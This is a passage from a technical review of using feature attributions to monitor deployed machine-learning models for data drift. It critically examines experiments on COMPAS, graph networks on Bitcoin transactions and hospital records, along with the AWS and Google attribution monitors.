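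The experiments covered images, audio and tables. The image experiments corrupted pictures from four datasets in eight ways, such as adding fog or speckles, and compared each pixel's attribution before and after. If a change in attribution indicates harm, undoing the corruption where attributions changed most should restore the most performance. But across the 32 combinations of dataset and corruption, the correlation between attribution change and restored performance averaged about 0.07 and never exceeded 0.32.

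Their own method attributes the change in the model's estimated loss instead of comparing attributions of its predictions. The method's correlation averaged about 0.62. It pairs each new case with the old case it most likely corresponds to, assumes that both have the same correct answer, and divides the estimated loss among the features. That assumption is reasonable for a dirty camera lens, but not for borrowers in a credit crisis, when people with the same application may no longer repay.

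The image test is somewhat unfair to attribution monitoring because it took the absolute change at each pixel, so a pixel where the corruption helped the model would score as high as one where it did damage. The test also measured whether attributions can locate the harm, but a monitor could in principle fail at that and still raise an alarm at the right time.

### FMMO: stable rankings, more false positives

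*FMMO* provides a more direct test on tabular data by comparing attributions with measured performance before and after a shift. It used a synthetic dataset and four real ones: COMPAS (7,214 criminal defendants), German Credit (1,000 borrowers), Communities and Crime (2,215 communities) and the US Consumer Expenditure Survey (16,789 records). A random forest and an XGBoost model were trained on each dataset, and the test data was then shifted in one of two ways. The first added random Gaussian noise to each numerical feature. The second, called the "uniform" shift, multiplied each feature by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and moved it up or down, with a strength chosen to damage the model. *FMMO* also tested one natural shift by training on the expenditure survey from 2017 to 2019 and testing on 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

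To monitor attributions, they ranked features by mean absolute TreeSHAP value and checked whether the same features stayed in the top 3, 5 or 10, and in the same order. They also fitted a small decision tree, called a surrogate, to imitate each model, and compared its most important features before and after the shift. The framework also includes a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones, and a monitor that estimates the model's performance from the model's confidence. It raises an alert if any of these signals crosses its limit.

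The most striking result comes from COMPAS, where the models predict whether a defendant will reoffend and a false positive is a defendant who was flagged but did not reoffend. After a strong shift in age and race, the random forest's false positive rate rose from 37.84% to 70.39% in the protected group and from 10.17% to 36.17% in the privileged group. The leading TreeSHAP features stayed largely the same, and age was not among the top five before or after the shift. The researchers call this a "fairness blind spot" and warn that an auditor who relied on stable attributions would approve the model.

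The warning is fair, but the blind spot is in the ranking, not in attributions in general. Suppose half of the protected group did not reoffend. A rise of 32.6 points in the false positive rate then means that the model wrongly flagged another 16% of the group. Accuracy fell by only four points, from 63.93% to 59.78%, so the model must also have correctly flagged another 12%. In total, it flagged about another 28% of the group, which can be seen without labels by counting the flags. A rise that large almost certainly raised the average predicted risk, and the changes in signed Shapley values must add up to the rise in that average, so a chart of signed attributions should have moved a lot.

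*FMMO* instead attributes the stability to the way local methods alter the data around each case and fit a simple model to the results. LIME works this way, but TreeSHAP calculates its values from the trees themselves.

The full results are also kinder to TreeSHAP than the researchers' conclusion, which is that it often stays stable while performance falls. There were 22 conditions. In 11 of them, the model's AUC (here, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) fell by more than 2.5 points. In the other 11, it fell by less than 1.5 points or not at all. Counting how often each signal changed in the two groups gives this table:

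| Signal | AUC fell by more than 2.5 points | AUC fell by less than 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP: different features in the top 3 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| TreeSHAP: different features in the top 5 | 7 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| TreeSHAP: different features in the top 10 | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| TreeSHAP: different order in the top 10 | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Surrogate tree: different features in the top 5 | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
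| Whole framework | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

A change in the set of top ten features separated the two groups almost perfectly. The shorter lists missed some serious failures. On the synthetic data with Gaussian noise, for example, the random forest's AUC dropped from 94.7 to 84.6 while its top five features stayed in the same order.

The ten out of eleven calls for caution because the best length for the list is clear only in hindsight, the conditions share datasets and models, and most of the damaging shifts were so severe that almost any monitor would have detected them. AUC also doesn't capture the harm in the COMPAS example, because a model can flag far more people while ranking them in nearly the same order. Still, the table doesn't support replacing TreeSHAP with the surrogate tree, which the researchers prefer for its sensitivity. The surrogate changed nearly as often when the model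 was fine as when it was failing.

One likely reason is that the researchers refitted the surrogate, a small tree that approximates the deployed model, on the shifted data. The deployed model stayed frozen, but small trees can change a lot when their training data change a little. With Gaussian noise added to the expenditure survey, the random forest's AUC went from 87.00 to 86.99, yet only two of the surrogate's top five features stayed in the top five. Refitting the surrogate on a fresh sample with no shift would have shown how much of this change came from refitting alone.

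The full framework raised an alert in all 22 conditions, but an alarm that was always on would have scored the same. The researchers acknowledge that they focused on detecting real drift, that this risks more false alarms, and that tests without drift are still needed. Without those tests, we can conclude very little from the framework's perfect detection rate.

### When only the answers change

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* injects a kind of shift that an attribution monitor cannot detect. The researchers trained an XGBoost model on a survey of mental health among technology workers to predict whether a person had sought treatment. They then built a causal model of the survey, in which each answer depends on certain others, so that they could weaken one dependency and generate new data with everything else unchanged.

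The experiment gradually weakened the link from "my mental health interferes with my work" to seeking treatment, to simulate people reporting the same problems but increasingly treating themselves. Precision fell below the chosen limit of 0.7 when the link was about 35% weaker, although this point ranged from 21% to 44% across repeated simulations.

The input monitors gave no useful warning. One of them compared the largest difference across all 22 features with a fixed limit and raised an alarm in nine of the first 15 steps, but these alarms came from sampling noise and were unrelated to the size of the drift. An operator who happened to investigate one at the right moment might have wrongly concluded that the monitor had detected the drift.

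Attributions could still have helped before the drift began. SHAP ranked interference with work as the model's most important feature, and that feature's relation to treatment later changed. An operator can't monitor this relation without labels, but could decide in advance to collect a few labels quickly for people who report interference.

With those labels, the lender could use SGShift, the method of Lyu and colleagues, to look for the feature responsible. To limit false discoveries, SGShift can use knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that have no relation of their own to the label. A real feature counts as shifted only if it explains clearly more than its copy. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the method identified the shifted features much more accurately than the alternatives. It is a tool for diagnosis, though, and the lender still has to wait for the first labels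 before using it.

### Caught, missed and flagged needlessly

The table below sorts the main injected shifts by what a monitor with a frozen model and a fixed baseline would have done.

| Injected shift | Effect on the model | Attribution monitor | Simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused feature moves | None | Correctly silent | Input charts raise a needless alarm |
| Two features swap ranges, $f = x_1 + x_2$ | None on accuracy | Needless alarm if the aim is to detect lost accuracy | Input charts raise the same alarm |
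| Correlation rises, $f = x_1x_2$ | Average prediction rises | Caught with signed values, practically missed with absolute ones | Chart of predictions catches it |
| Correlation rises, $f = x_1 + x_2$ | Predictions spread out | Missed by separate charts | Chart of the predictions' spread catches it |
| Strong rescaling of the inputs | AUC usually falls | Mostly caught by the top 10, often missed by the top 3 | Input classifier |
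| Shift in age and race, COMPAS | Many more false positives | Missed by rankings | Count of people flagged |
| Weaker link between a feature and the answer | Precision falls | Missed | Labels |

Most of the misses come from the summary, not the attributions. Rankings and absolute values discard the direction and size of a change, which an operator can avoid simply by also charting signed averages. The last row is the exception because the attributions themselves lack the information, so no summary can recover it.

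Unnecessary alarms are harder to judge because hardly any of these experiments included a shift that should not have triggered one. The experiments also compare a single period before a shift with a single period after it, so they can't show whether an alarm would have come before the shift did damage. Szandala and Raczkowski measured this directly on streams of graphs.

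## An experiment on whether attributions move before a model fails

Szandala and Raczkowski wrote down their predictions for six kinds of drift before measuring lead times in their main experiment. Two of the six, a harmless change and a sudden failure, serve as controls.

### Graphs, masks and prediction sets

The models in the experiment classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as transactions joined by payments. Each model is a graph neural network. It represents each node as a list of numbers and updates that list several times by mixing in the neighbouring nodes' lists. It then adds up the lists of all the nodes and uses the sum to predict a class for the whole graph.

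In the synthetic experiments, each graph has 25 nodes and a few random edges. Graphs of the positive class also contain a dense cluster of seven nodes, B, and about two thirds of them contain a second cluster, A. Each step of the stream is a batch of 64 graphs. The classifier learns from the first 22 steps, and the next 23 supply the baseline. Drift runs from step 55 to step 115 while the model stays frozen.

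The attributions are edge masks, which give each edge a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it contributed to the prediction. A second, smaller network called PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, produces the masks by learning which edges the classifier needs to reach the same prediction. Once trained, it can explain new graphs without retraining, so computing the masks for a batch takes only about 12 milliseconds. A change in the mask is only indirect evidence about the model. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, warns that nobody has solved how to check whether such explanations are faithful.

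Harm here means a loss of coverage, a term from conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain the method in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Instead of a single class, a conformal predictor gives a set of classes that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, in this case 90%:

1. Run the model on labelled calibration cases from outside its training data.
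2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class.
3. Use roughly the 90th percentile of these scores as the threshold, $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new case, include every class whose score is no higher than $\hat{q}$.

Coverage is the share of prediction sets that contain the correct class. Even for a bad model, it averages at least 90% if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, but drift can break this guarantee. Measuring coverage requires labels, so coverage serves only to judge the monitor afterwards.

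Coverage is a strict measure of harm. The median threshold in the synthetic experiments was 0.018, and at that threshold a class enters the prediction set only if the model gives it a probability of at least 98.2%. A graph whose true class gets 97% counts as a failure, even though the model's best guess is right. Coverage tends to fail before accuracy does, so it is harder for the attributions to move before the failure.

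The threshold can also be too strict. When the model was very confident, the threshold was almost zero, and coverage fell by up to 53 points after harmless changes. Szandala and Raczkowski avoided this by making some of the synthetic graphs harder to classify, but coverage still fluctuated in 7 of 30 harmless runs.

They dated the onset of harm by running the Page-Hinkley test on the shortfall in coverage, and dated the alarm in the same way. When coverage declines gradually, the shortfall has to build up before the test detects it, so the harm starts somewhat earlier than its recorded date. The measured leads are therefore probably slightly too long.

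### Two repairs to the series

The simplest series tracks what fraction of the mask weight on the most important edges has disappeared since the reference window. On graphs, this fraction reflects changes in the inputs as well as changes in the model. Suppose an edge appears in 80% of graphs and has a weight of 0.9 whenever it appears, so its average over the batch is 0.72. If it later appears in only 40% of graphs, the average falls to 0.36, although the model uses the edge just as much when it is present. Dividing the average by the fraction of graphs that contain the edge gives 0.9 both times.

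To test this repair, Szandala and Raczkowski added a decoy cluster that looked like A and faded on the same schedule but was unrelated to the label. They then ranked edges by lost importance. With the raw series, the decoy's edges took all the top places. When they divided the series by presence, edges that mattered took 62% of the top places.

Node labels cause a different problem. A credit model's income column always contains incomes, but node 7 in one transaction graph is unrelated to node 7 in the next. When the researchers shuffled the labels of every graph in a batch, which left the graphs themselves unchanged, the series moved by 0.69 on synthetic graphs and 0.83 on Bitcoin graphs, as if most of the important weight had gone.

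Their solution is to group edges by structural role. They sort nodes into four bins by number of edges (up to 1, 2–3, 4–6, and 7 or more), and an edge's role is the pair of bins at its two ends, which gives ten possible roles. Shuffling labels doesn't change how many edges a node has, so the new series moved by 0.0 after a shuffle. A finer scheme split the 25-node graphs into thousands of roles, and the monitor then missed most of the drift.

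The main series in the experiment, called the mass channel, is the fraction of weight lost by the six most important roles. It divides by how common each role was in the reference window, not by how common it is now. This fixed denominator only rescales the numbers, so the series falls whenever edges in an important role disappear, whether or not the model relied on them. This weakness undoes much of the first repair.

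The researchers did this on purpose, because dividing by current presence also cancels the loss the monitor is meant to detect. In a direct comparison on disappearing nodes, the division halved the lead from 13 steps to 6.5. But the decoy test used the version indexed by individual edges, so nobody knows whether the mass channel would ignore a fading decoy.

### Why the attributions might move first

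Szandala and Raczkowski expect attributions to move before a model fails when the model has two ways to reach the right answer. If cluster A fades while cluster B is intact, the model can still recognise a positive graph from B, so its output stays correct. The attributions shift from A to B immediately, but the output fails only when B fades too.

Shapley values can change while a model's output stays the same. Suppose a model outputs 1 if it finds A or B, and 0 if it finds neither. When both are present, whichever is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.5. If A disappears, its value falls to 0 and B's rises to 1. The output is still 1, so a chart of the outputs would not show the change.

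Some attribution methods would miss this. If a method scores A by deleting it and checking whether the output changes, A gets 0 at the start, because B is still there, and 0 after A has faded. In a ten-run comparison, the alarm came 24.5 steps before the harm with masks, 22 steps before it with a gradient method, and 7 steps after it with a deletion-based score. Replacing the Page-Hinkley test with a CUSUM chart or ADWIN made little difference.

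By the same reasoning, there should be no lead if both clusters collapse at once, because the model never relies on B alone. If neither cluster changes, there should be no alarm.

### What happened in the registered tests

The researchers ran each kind of drift with 30 random seeds. In the first four rows below, A changes first, and B starts to fade 36 steps after the drift begins. They also ran a seventh condition, covariate drift, which they expected to cause harm that the mass channel would miss. The last two columns give the median lead in steps, or the number of runs with an alarm.

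| Drift | What changes | Prediction | Mass channel | With second channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinning | A's edges become sparser | Early alarm | +9 | +14.5 |
| Removal | A's nodes disappear | Early alarm | +13 | +13 |
| Mixed | Removal, plus irrelevant new edges | Early alarm | +8 | +8 |
| Added nodes | A's edges take a detour through new nodes | Early alarm | −14 | +8.5 |
| Knockout | A and B collapse together | No lead | −1 | 0 |
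| Harmless | Irrelevant new edges only | No alarm | 0 of 30 runs | 1 of 10 held-out runs |
| Covariate | Random edges become more common | Harm without an alarm | 0 of 30 runs | 29 of 30 runs |

Five of the six registered predictions held for the mass channel. The leads for thinning, removal and mixed drift were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but under thinning and mixed drift, 30% of the runs had no lead. Larger graphs of 50 to 100 nodes gave similar or longer leads under removal and mixed drift.

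The prediction for added nodes failed badly, because the alarm came 14 steps after the harm. When an edge inside A is rerouted through a new node, the new edges have the same role as the old one, so the total for that role hardly changes. Making the roles coarser or finer didn't help.

Szandala and Raczkowski then added a second channel, which tracks how the weight is distributed over the roles rather than how much there is. An alarm from either channel counts. This changed the result from −14 to +8.5, but they acknowledge that they designed the channel after seeing the failure. They chose its threshold on 20 harmless runs and had one false alarm in the 10 they had set aside. With so few runs, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

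Under covariate drift, coverage failed in all 30 runs and the mass channel never raised an alarm. The researchers say this is because the drift left the model's reasoning in place, but their figures suggest that the monitor's one-sided design may also have contributed. The correlation between the mass channel and the shortfall in coverage was −0.88, so the series did move as coverage failed, but toward more weight, and the monitor raises an alarm only for less. A rank correlation doesn't measure how far the series moved, so a two-sided chart might or might not have caught the change.

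This also makes the absence of false alarms on harmless drift less impressive. The harmless condition adds edges, and a monitor that only detects losses is unlikely to react to additions. A real test of the mass channel would remove edges the model doesn't need, and none of the seven conditions does that.

Leads were also longer when more time passed between the start of the drift and the loss of coverage, with a reported correlation of 0.79 over 150 runs. This is partly automatic, because both periods end at the loss of coverage and lengthen when it comes later. If the alarm always came at the same step, the correlation would be perfect.

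### Models with and without a second route

Differences between the 30 models provide the more convincing evidence for the mechanism. Szandala and Raczkowski deleted A from the reference graphs and measured each frozen model's accuracy. They had set a pass mark of 96% in advance, and 18 models passed and 12 failed, purely because of random variation in training.

The 18 models with a good second route had median leads of 29 steps under removal, 20.5 under thinning and 14 under mixed drift. The other 12 had a median lead of −3.5 steps across the three kinds of drift, and fewer than half of their runs had any lead. The researchers conclude that a model without a second route gives no warning.

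That is slightly too strong. Under removal, 28 of the 30 runs had a positive lead, including all 18 redundant models and 10 of the other 12. One possible reason is that the mass channel falls when A's nodes disappear, whether or not the model has a second route. A model that is 95% accurate without A also fails the test, although it clearly has some kind of second route.

Even when a second route existed, it was often unreliable. Under removal, coverage typically failed 30 steps after the drift began, before B started to fade at 36. So in many runs, losing A alone was enough to make coverage fail.

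The researchers acknowledge two practical drawbacks. The test needs labels, and the operator has to know which part of the input will erode. The labels are the smaller problem, because the operator can use old training data before the model goes into service.

### Monitoring the graph directly

A much simpler monitor compares nodes' current edge counts with those in the reference window, without using the model. Szandala and Raczkowski gave every monitor the lowest threshold that produced no alarms in the 30 harmless runs. Across all the harmful runs, the edge-counting monitor raised an alarm a median of 8 steps before the harm, compared with 3 for the mass channel. It also raised an alarm in all 30 covariate runs. The model's own uncertainty gave no advance warning at any threshold.

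An operator who only wants to know whether drift is harmful would have done better by counting edges. But this simple monitor needed careful tuning. At the default threshold, it raised false alarms in 87% of the harmless runs, and few operators have 30 examples of harmless drift to tune it on.

The researchers argue for using attributions on the grounds that their alarms are specific to changes in what the model relies on. This argument would be good for a series that divides by current presence, but it is weaker for the mass channel, which also falls when edges disappear for reasons unrelated to the model.

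### Bitcoin transactions

For a test on real data, Szandala and Raczkowski used the Elliptic data set, which Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019) released with *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*. It contains 203,769 Bitcoin transactions in 49 time steps about two weeks apart, with 4,545 labelled as illicit and 42,019 as licit. Around each labelled transaction, Szandala and Raczkowski extracted a graph of at most 30 transactions within two payments of it, and they trained a model to tell illicit from licit.

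The experiment began with a drift injected in two stages. The first stage gradually removed the busiest neighbouring transaction from each graph. The second made illicit transactions look licit by copying features from licit ones, as a criminal might try to do. The mass channel raised an alarm during the first stage in all 15 runs. Harm became measurable in 14 of them, and the alarm preceded it by a median of 27 steps.

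The 27 steps depend heavily on the experiment's design. The researchers chose to remove the busy neighbours first and add the disguises later, but real criminals needn't work in that order. If the second stage had never come, an alarm in the first might have been false. The steps also don't correspond to fortnights, because each batch was a random draw from one pool of graphs.

In 15 further runs without drift, the mass channel raised no false alarms, while the edge-counting monitor raised two and the second attribution channel three. A difference of three runs in 15 could easily be due to chance.

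Coverage was useless as a measure of harm. The researchers had set a separate threshold for each class, since Angelopoulos and Bates point out that an overall 90% guarantee can hold even if all the errors fall in one group. But the model was so poor at recognising some illicit transactions that the illicit threshold rose to at least 0.99 in 14 of 15 runs. Almost every prediction set then included "illicit", so the guarantee held but was uninformative. The researchers instead measured harm by accuracy on batches with a fixed mix of classes.

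The data set also contains a real disruption, the closure of a dark market at step 43. Weber and colleagues found that every method did poorly afterwards, even a random forest that they retrained after each step. Szandala and Raczkowski trained their model on steps 1–12, calibrated it on steps 13–25 and monitored it from step 26. None of their label-free monitors gave a warning, and neither attribution channel raised an alarm in any of the 15 runs. With one threshold for both classes, coverage of illicit transactions dropped to 8% after the closure while overall coverage rose to 93%, so an operator tracking only overall coverage would have seen an improvement.

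The researchers treat the closure as a real-world knockout, too sudden for any early warning, and say that the new illicit transactions looked different from the old ones. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) instead blames the drop in the illicit share of labelled transactions, because it fell from 11.1% to 1.8% in a single step while the input features barely moved. But a frozen model should catch the same proportion of illicit transactions however rare they are, as long as they look the same. One of Maganti's models caught 54% on average before the closure and 9% afterwards. It caught only 4% at step 49, even though the illicit share was back to 11.8%. A change in how illicit transactions looked fits these numbers better, and such transactions are too rare to move the features much overall.

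The harm may not have been sudden. With a separate threshold for each class, coverage of illicit transactions failed in 14 of 15 runs, at a median of three steps (about six weeks) before the closure. If that is right, some of the damage built up before the closure, and the attributions missed that too.

Edges may also be the wrong thing to watch in this data set. Maganti found that one graph model had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with randomly shuffled edges (0.38) than with the real ones (0.29). A random forest that used only each transaction's features beat every graph model. The mask covers only edges, not features, so it may describe the part of the model that matters least.

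### What carries over to other models

The idea of a second route also applies beyond graphs. A credit model might recognise a risky applicant from either a low bureau score or high card balances. A lender could test this on old applications with known outcomes by replacing each bureau score with one from a random other applicant and measuring how much accuracy remains. A model with ten features needs only ten such tests, so the lender can test every feature instead of guessing which one will erode. Testing features one at a time would still miss cases where several erode together.

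A tabular monitor also avoids the relabelling problem and, unlike the mass channel, can chart signed attributions in both directions. But the mechanism covers only harm that starts with the loss of something the model uses, so a second route doesn't help with a pure concept shift.

The lead times don't carry over at all, because they depend on schedules the researchers set. Measuring them was still worthwhile, since ordinary detection scores can hide large differences in timing. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compared alarms for language models that get stuck in loops. Four alarms were equally good at identifying failed responses, but one of them gave warnings during more than three times as much of the period before failure as two of the others did.

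Szandala and Raczkowski acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their monitor on natural harm that develops gradually, where it should be most useful. Such a test would also have to count how often a model loses one of its routes but keeps working for years, because in a redundant model each such loss would set off an early alarm with no harm to follow.

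## Attribution monitoring of systems in use

Researchers designed most of the failures described so far, though the closure of the Bitcoin market is one exception. Records from hospitals and companies contain unplanned failures, which are more realistic but harder to interpret. The records rarely show what a different monitor would have done, or how often the same signal appeared when nothing was wrong.

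### Attributing a hospital model's errors

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used records of 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals between 2012 and 2016. They trained a model on the first year of data to predict how long each patient would spend in the operating room, using 2,185 features. They then ran it on the next three years of data as if the hospitals had deployed it.

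They attributed the model's squared error instead of its prediction. Suppose the model would predict 120 minutes for a patient without the type of procedure as an input, and 170 minutes given that the patient is having an ablation for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). If the procedure takes 180 minutes, including the procedure type cuts the squared error from 3,600 to 100, so its attribution is −3,500. If ablations later get faster and the procedure takes 130 minutes, including it raises the squared error from 100 to 1,600, and the attribution becomes +1,500. An ordinary attribution would be 50 minutes in both cases, because the prediction is still 170 minutes.

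The researchers introduced one fault on purpose. After two thirds of the data, they relabelled operating room 6 as room 13 and room 13 as room 6. The model's overall error showed no sign of the swap, because few procedures took place in those rooms. But the chart for the room 6 feature moved clearly from negative to positive, meaning the feature had started to make the predictions worse.

They also found two changes they hadn't known about. The error attributed to general anesthesia spiked early in the simulated deployment because a software fault at one hospital had left the anesthesia field blank. The atrial fibrillation feature reduced the error at first but gradually came to increase it, because new catheters and specialized staff had made ablations faster.

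Attributing the error requires knowing the true outcome. A hospital knows an operation's duration as soon as the patient leaves the operating room, but a lender would have to wait nine months to draw the same chart.

Ordinary attributions would probably have caught only one of the three problems. The blank anesthesia field changed the model's inputs, so its attributions would have changed, although a count of blank fields would have caught it too. The faster ablations were a concept shift, which attributions of a frozen model can't detect. Lundberg and colleagues point out that charts of the inputs would miss the swapped rooms if the hospital used both equally often. Charts of ordinary attributions would mostly miss the swap for the same reason, unless the model combined the room with other features.

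The trend for atrial fibrillation is too strong to have arisen by chance among 2,185 charts. Its p-value was $5.4 \times 10^{-19}$, which is still only about $10^{-15}$ after multiplying by 2,185 to correct for the number of charts. But the researchers set no alarm limits and didn't count how many other charts shifted without a meaningful cause. A hospital that adopted the method would need that count before deciding how many charts its staff could watch.

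### An emergency department at the start of the pandemic

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, used attributions of predictions, which can be computed without knowing outcomes. Their data covered 82,402 visits to the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital, in England, between April 2019 and April 2020. An XGBoost model predicted at triage whether the hospital would admit the patient, from details such as age, vital signs, main complaint and means of arrival. They trained it on the first 40,309 visits and tested it on the next 37,367, which came before the national lockdown of 23 March 2020, and on the 4,726 after it.

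Each patient's absolute SHAP values were scaled to add up to one, because otherwise a rise in the admission rate would move the whole series. These shares were then averaged by week. Respiration rate, means of arrival and the triage discriminator (a more specific description of the complaint) gained the most importance when the pandemic began. The two general complaint fields and the number of existing conditions lost the most.

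The model's AUC was 0.856 before lockdown and 0.826 after it. In the first weeks of March, the weekly AUC was still within its normal range, but the attributions had begun to change. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that such a change could prompt retraining before performance falls significantly.

The weekly AUC was too noisy to date the decline, so the timing is weaker evidence than it appears. The published intervals imply a 95% interval for a single week of about ±0.018 with the usual 1,500 visits, and about ±0.027 after lockdown, when weekly visits fell to about 850. The total decline was only 0.030, and half of it could have occurred undetected in early March. The attributions may therefore have changed at the same time as the model's performance, or even after it.

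Simpler signals had also changed by then. Fewer patients were walking in, and staff were recording vital signs for a larger share of those who came. The importance of respiration rate may have risen partly because more patients had one on record. A weekly count of missing measurements would have shown this increase in recording without a model.

The series for respiration rate had also peaked in December 2019, while the model's performance was stable. The researchers tentatively attribute this peak to the flu season and see it as a possible early warning of disease in the community. A hospital might well want such a warning, but for someone monitoring the model's accuracy it would have been a false alarm. The data covered only 13 months and included no earlier winter for comparison.

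Average precision rose during the pandemic because it depends on how common admissions are, and a larger share of patients needed a bed. But at a setting that caught 75% of admissions, the model more often predicted admission for patients who went home. An operator who had measured harm by average precision would have recorded no harm and counted every alarm in March as false.

### How much explanations change from year to year

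To judge whether a change in attributions is unusual, an operator needs to know how much they change in ordinary years. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026), in *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, measured this on field trials of maize, with 107,399 observations from about 270 combinations of site and year. They fitted explanations to five years of data and compared them with explanations fitted to the following year. This is closer to retraining a model every year than to monitoring a frozen one, and they don't propose it as an alarm.

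Each explanation consists of 16 signed numbers, one for each measure of growing conditions, such as heat during flowering. A regression supplies the signs, and TreeSHAP values help determine the weights. The researchers explained a coarse target, the average yield at a site, and a finer one, how strongly yield at that site depended on the plants' genes, as summarized by one main axis of genetic variation. They compared explanations by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two explanations point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

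Before analyzing the 2024 season, they fixed the 16 measures, the method and a forecast. They predicted a similarity of 0.831 for average yield, with an 80% interval from 0.755 to 0.942. The actual similarity was 0.811, and 14 of the 16 measures had the predicted sign. They made no forecast for the genetic explanation because it had varied too much in the past. It scored 0.271.

Fixing the analysis in advance prevents choosing a method afterwards because it makes the results look better, a safeguard that most work on attributions lacks. But one result inside an 80% interval is a mild test. The lowest and highest of the five earlier results, 0.736 and 0.962, both fell outside that interval.

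They also repeated the TreeSHAP step with five random seeds. The table gives the average similarity over the seeds:

| Year | Average yield | Genetic effect on yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.777 | 0.870 |
| 2020 | 0.826 | 0.029 |
| 2021 | 0.741 | 0.390 |
| 2022 | 0.920 | 0.308 |
| 2023 | 0.964 | 0.212 |
| 2024 | 0.809 | 0.265 |

The standard deviation between seeds was never above 0.026, so random seeds can't explain the differences between years. With all five seeds, the genetic explanation held up better than the one for average yield in 2019 and worse in every later year. But the researchers varied only the weights and kept the regression results fixed, so the check covers just part of the method.

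The similarity of the genetic explanations after 2019 was barely above chance. Two unrelated lists of 16 numbers have an average similarity of 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$, so values between 0.2 and 0.4 are unremarkable. The 16 numbers for the 2024 season were also estimated from only 22 sites. Resampling the data within one period gave similarities of 0.77 to 0.95, which suggests that the explanations were not pure noise, but resamples of the same sites share any peculiarities of those sites.

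Fine detail doesn't always make explanations unstable. For grain moisture, the median similarity was 0.907 for the site average and 0.859 for the genetic effect.

When the researchers divided past sites at random instead of by year, the median similarity of the genetic explanations rose from 0.295 to 0.512. This is the most useful result for anyone setting alarm limits, because a company that set its limits by randomly splitting old data would expect too much stability and get alarms in ordinary years. The audit compares explanations with each other and not with the accuracy of predictions, so it can't show whether a low similarity in any year in the table was a warning or a false alarm.

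### Amazon's ranking score

Amazon's monitor compares the ranking of features in live data with their ranking in the training data. Its score is the normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that search engineers use to judge whether the best results are at the top:

$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature ranked $i$th in the training data, $f'_i$ is the feature ranked $i$th in the live data, and $a(f)$ is a feature's attribution in the training data. A score of 1 means the ranking has not changed. The monitor raises an alert when the score is below 0.90.

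AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the example of a college admissions model. In training, the attributions are 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. In live data they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, which reverses their order. The drift score is a ratio of two weighted sums of the training attributions, with smaller weights for lower-ranked features. The numerator ranks the features by their live attributions and is $0.05 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.716$. The denominator ranks them by their training attributions and is $0.70 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.041$. The score is 0.69, which triggers an alert.

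The live attributions affect the NDCG only through their order. If the SAT score's attribution fell from 0.70 to 0.06 and the other two features' attributions stayed the same, the SAT score would drop to second place and the NDCG would be 0.93. The monitor would raise no alert, although the model had almost stopped using its most important feature.

The NDCG score gets less sensitive as a model relies on more features. For example, a model might have ten features with training attributions of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. If a broken data feed reduces the top feature's attribution to zero, that feature falls from first place to last, but the NDCG is still 0.94, above the fixed limit of 0.90. An attribution monitor should catch this kind of failure, so 0.90 is a poor default. This weakness is consistent with the poor results that Mougan Navarro found for feature rankings.

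AWS closed SageMaker Model Monitor and Clarify, the service that computes its attributions, to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using the monitor, but AWS plans no new features for it, according to *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*. *Clarify availability change* advises customers to run the SHAP library on a schedule instead. AWS mentions no problem with the method in either notice. IT Brief New Zealand lists nine SageMaker features that Amazon moved to maintenance, including a debugger and a data-labelling service, so the company was probably just trimming its products.

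### Google's alert of October 2019

Google's monitor compares the size of attributions rather than their order. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) explains that it measures how far each feature's mean absolute attribution has moved from the baseline, in the same units as the prediction. In the example with ten features, it would register the loss of the top feature as a change of 10 units.

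They also describe how, in October 2019, a monitoring service alerted the Google engineer Claudiu Gruia that one feature had lost importance in a model that recommended content to users. An infrastructure migration had left the feature, which another team generated, missing in many cases. After Gruia retrained the model, it relied on two other features instead, and its quality recovered.

This is good evidence that attribution alarms can lead to a useful repair, but it doesn't show that they give early warning. Taly and Sato say only that the loss of importance was "associated with a large drop in the model's accuracy", not which came first or how long the fault had lasted. A chart of missing values would presumably have caught the fault as well. The story also appeared in an announcement of the new product, which would be unlikely to mention useless alerts.

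Taly and Sato also explain how the monitor can fail. Suppose the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, and the model outputs the value of the first feature. The model is always right in training, where the second feature is always 0, and always wrong in live data, where the second feature is always 1. The first feature is 1 half the time in both periods, so its attributions don't change. A chart of the second feature would show the shift, so they recommend monitoring the inputs as well.

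Google's example of a false alarm uses the same model, but the first feature is now always 1 and the second always 0. The input has drifted, yet the model is still always right. Google's own summary might not change in this case. With the training data as the baseline, the first feature's attributions used to be 0.5 or −0.5 and are now always 0.5, so their mean absolute value stays the same.

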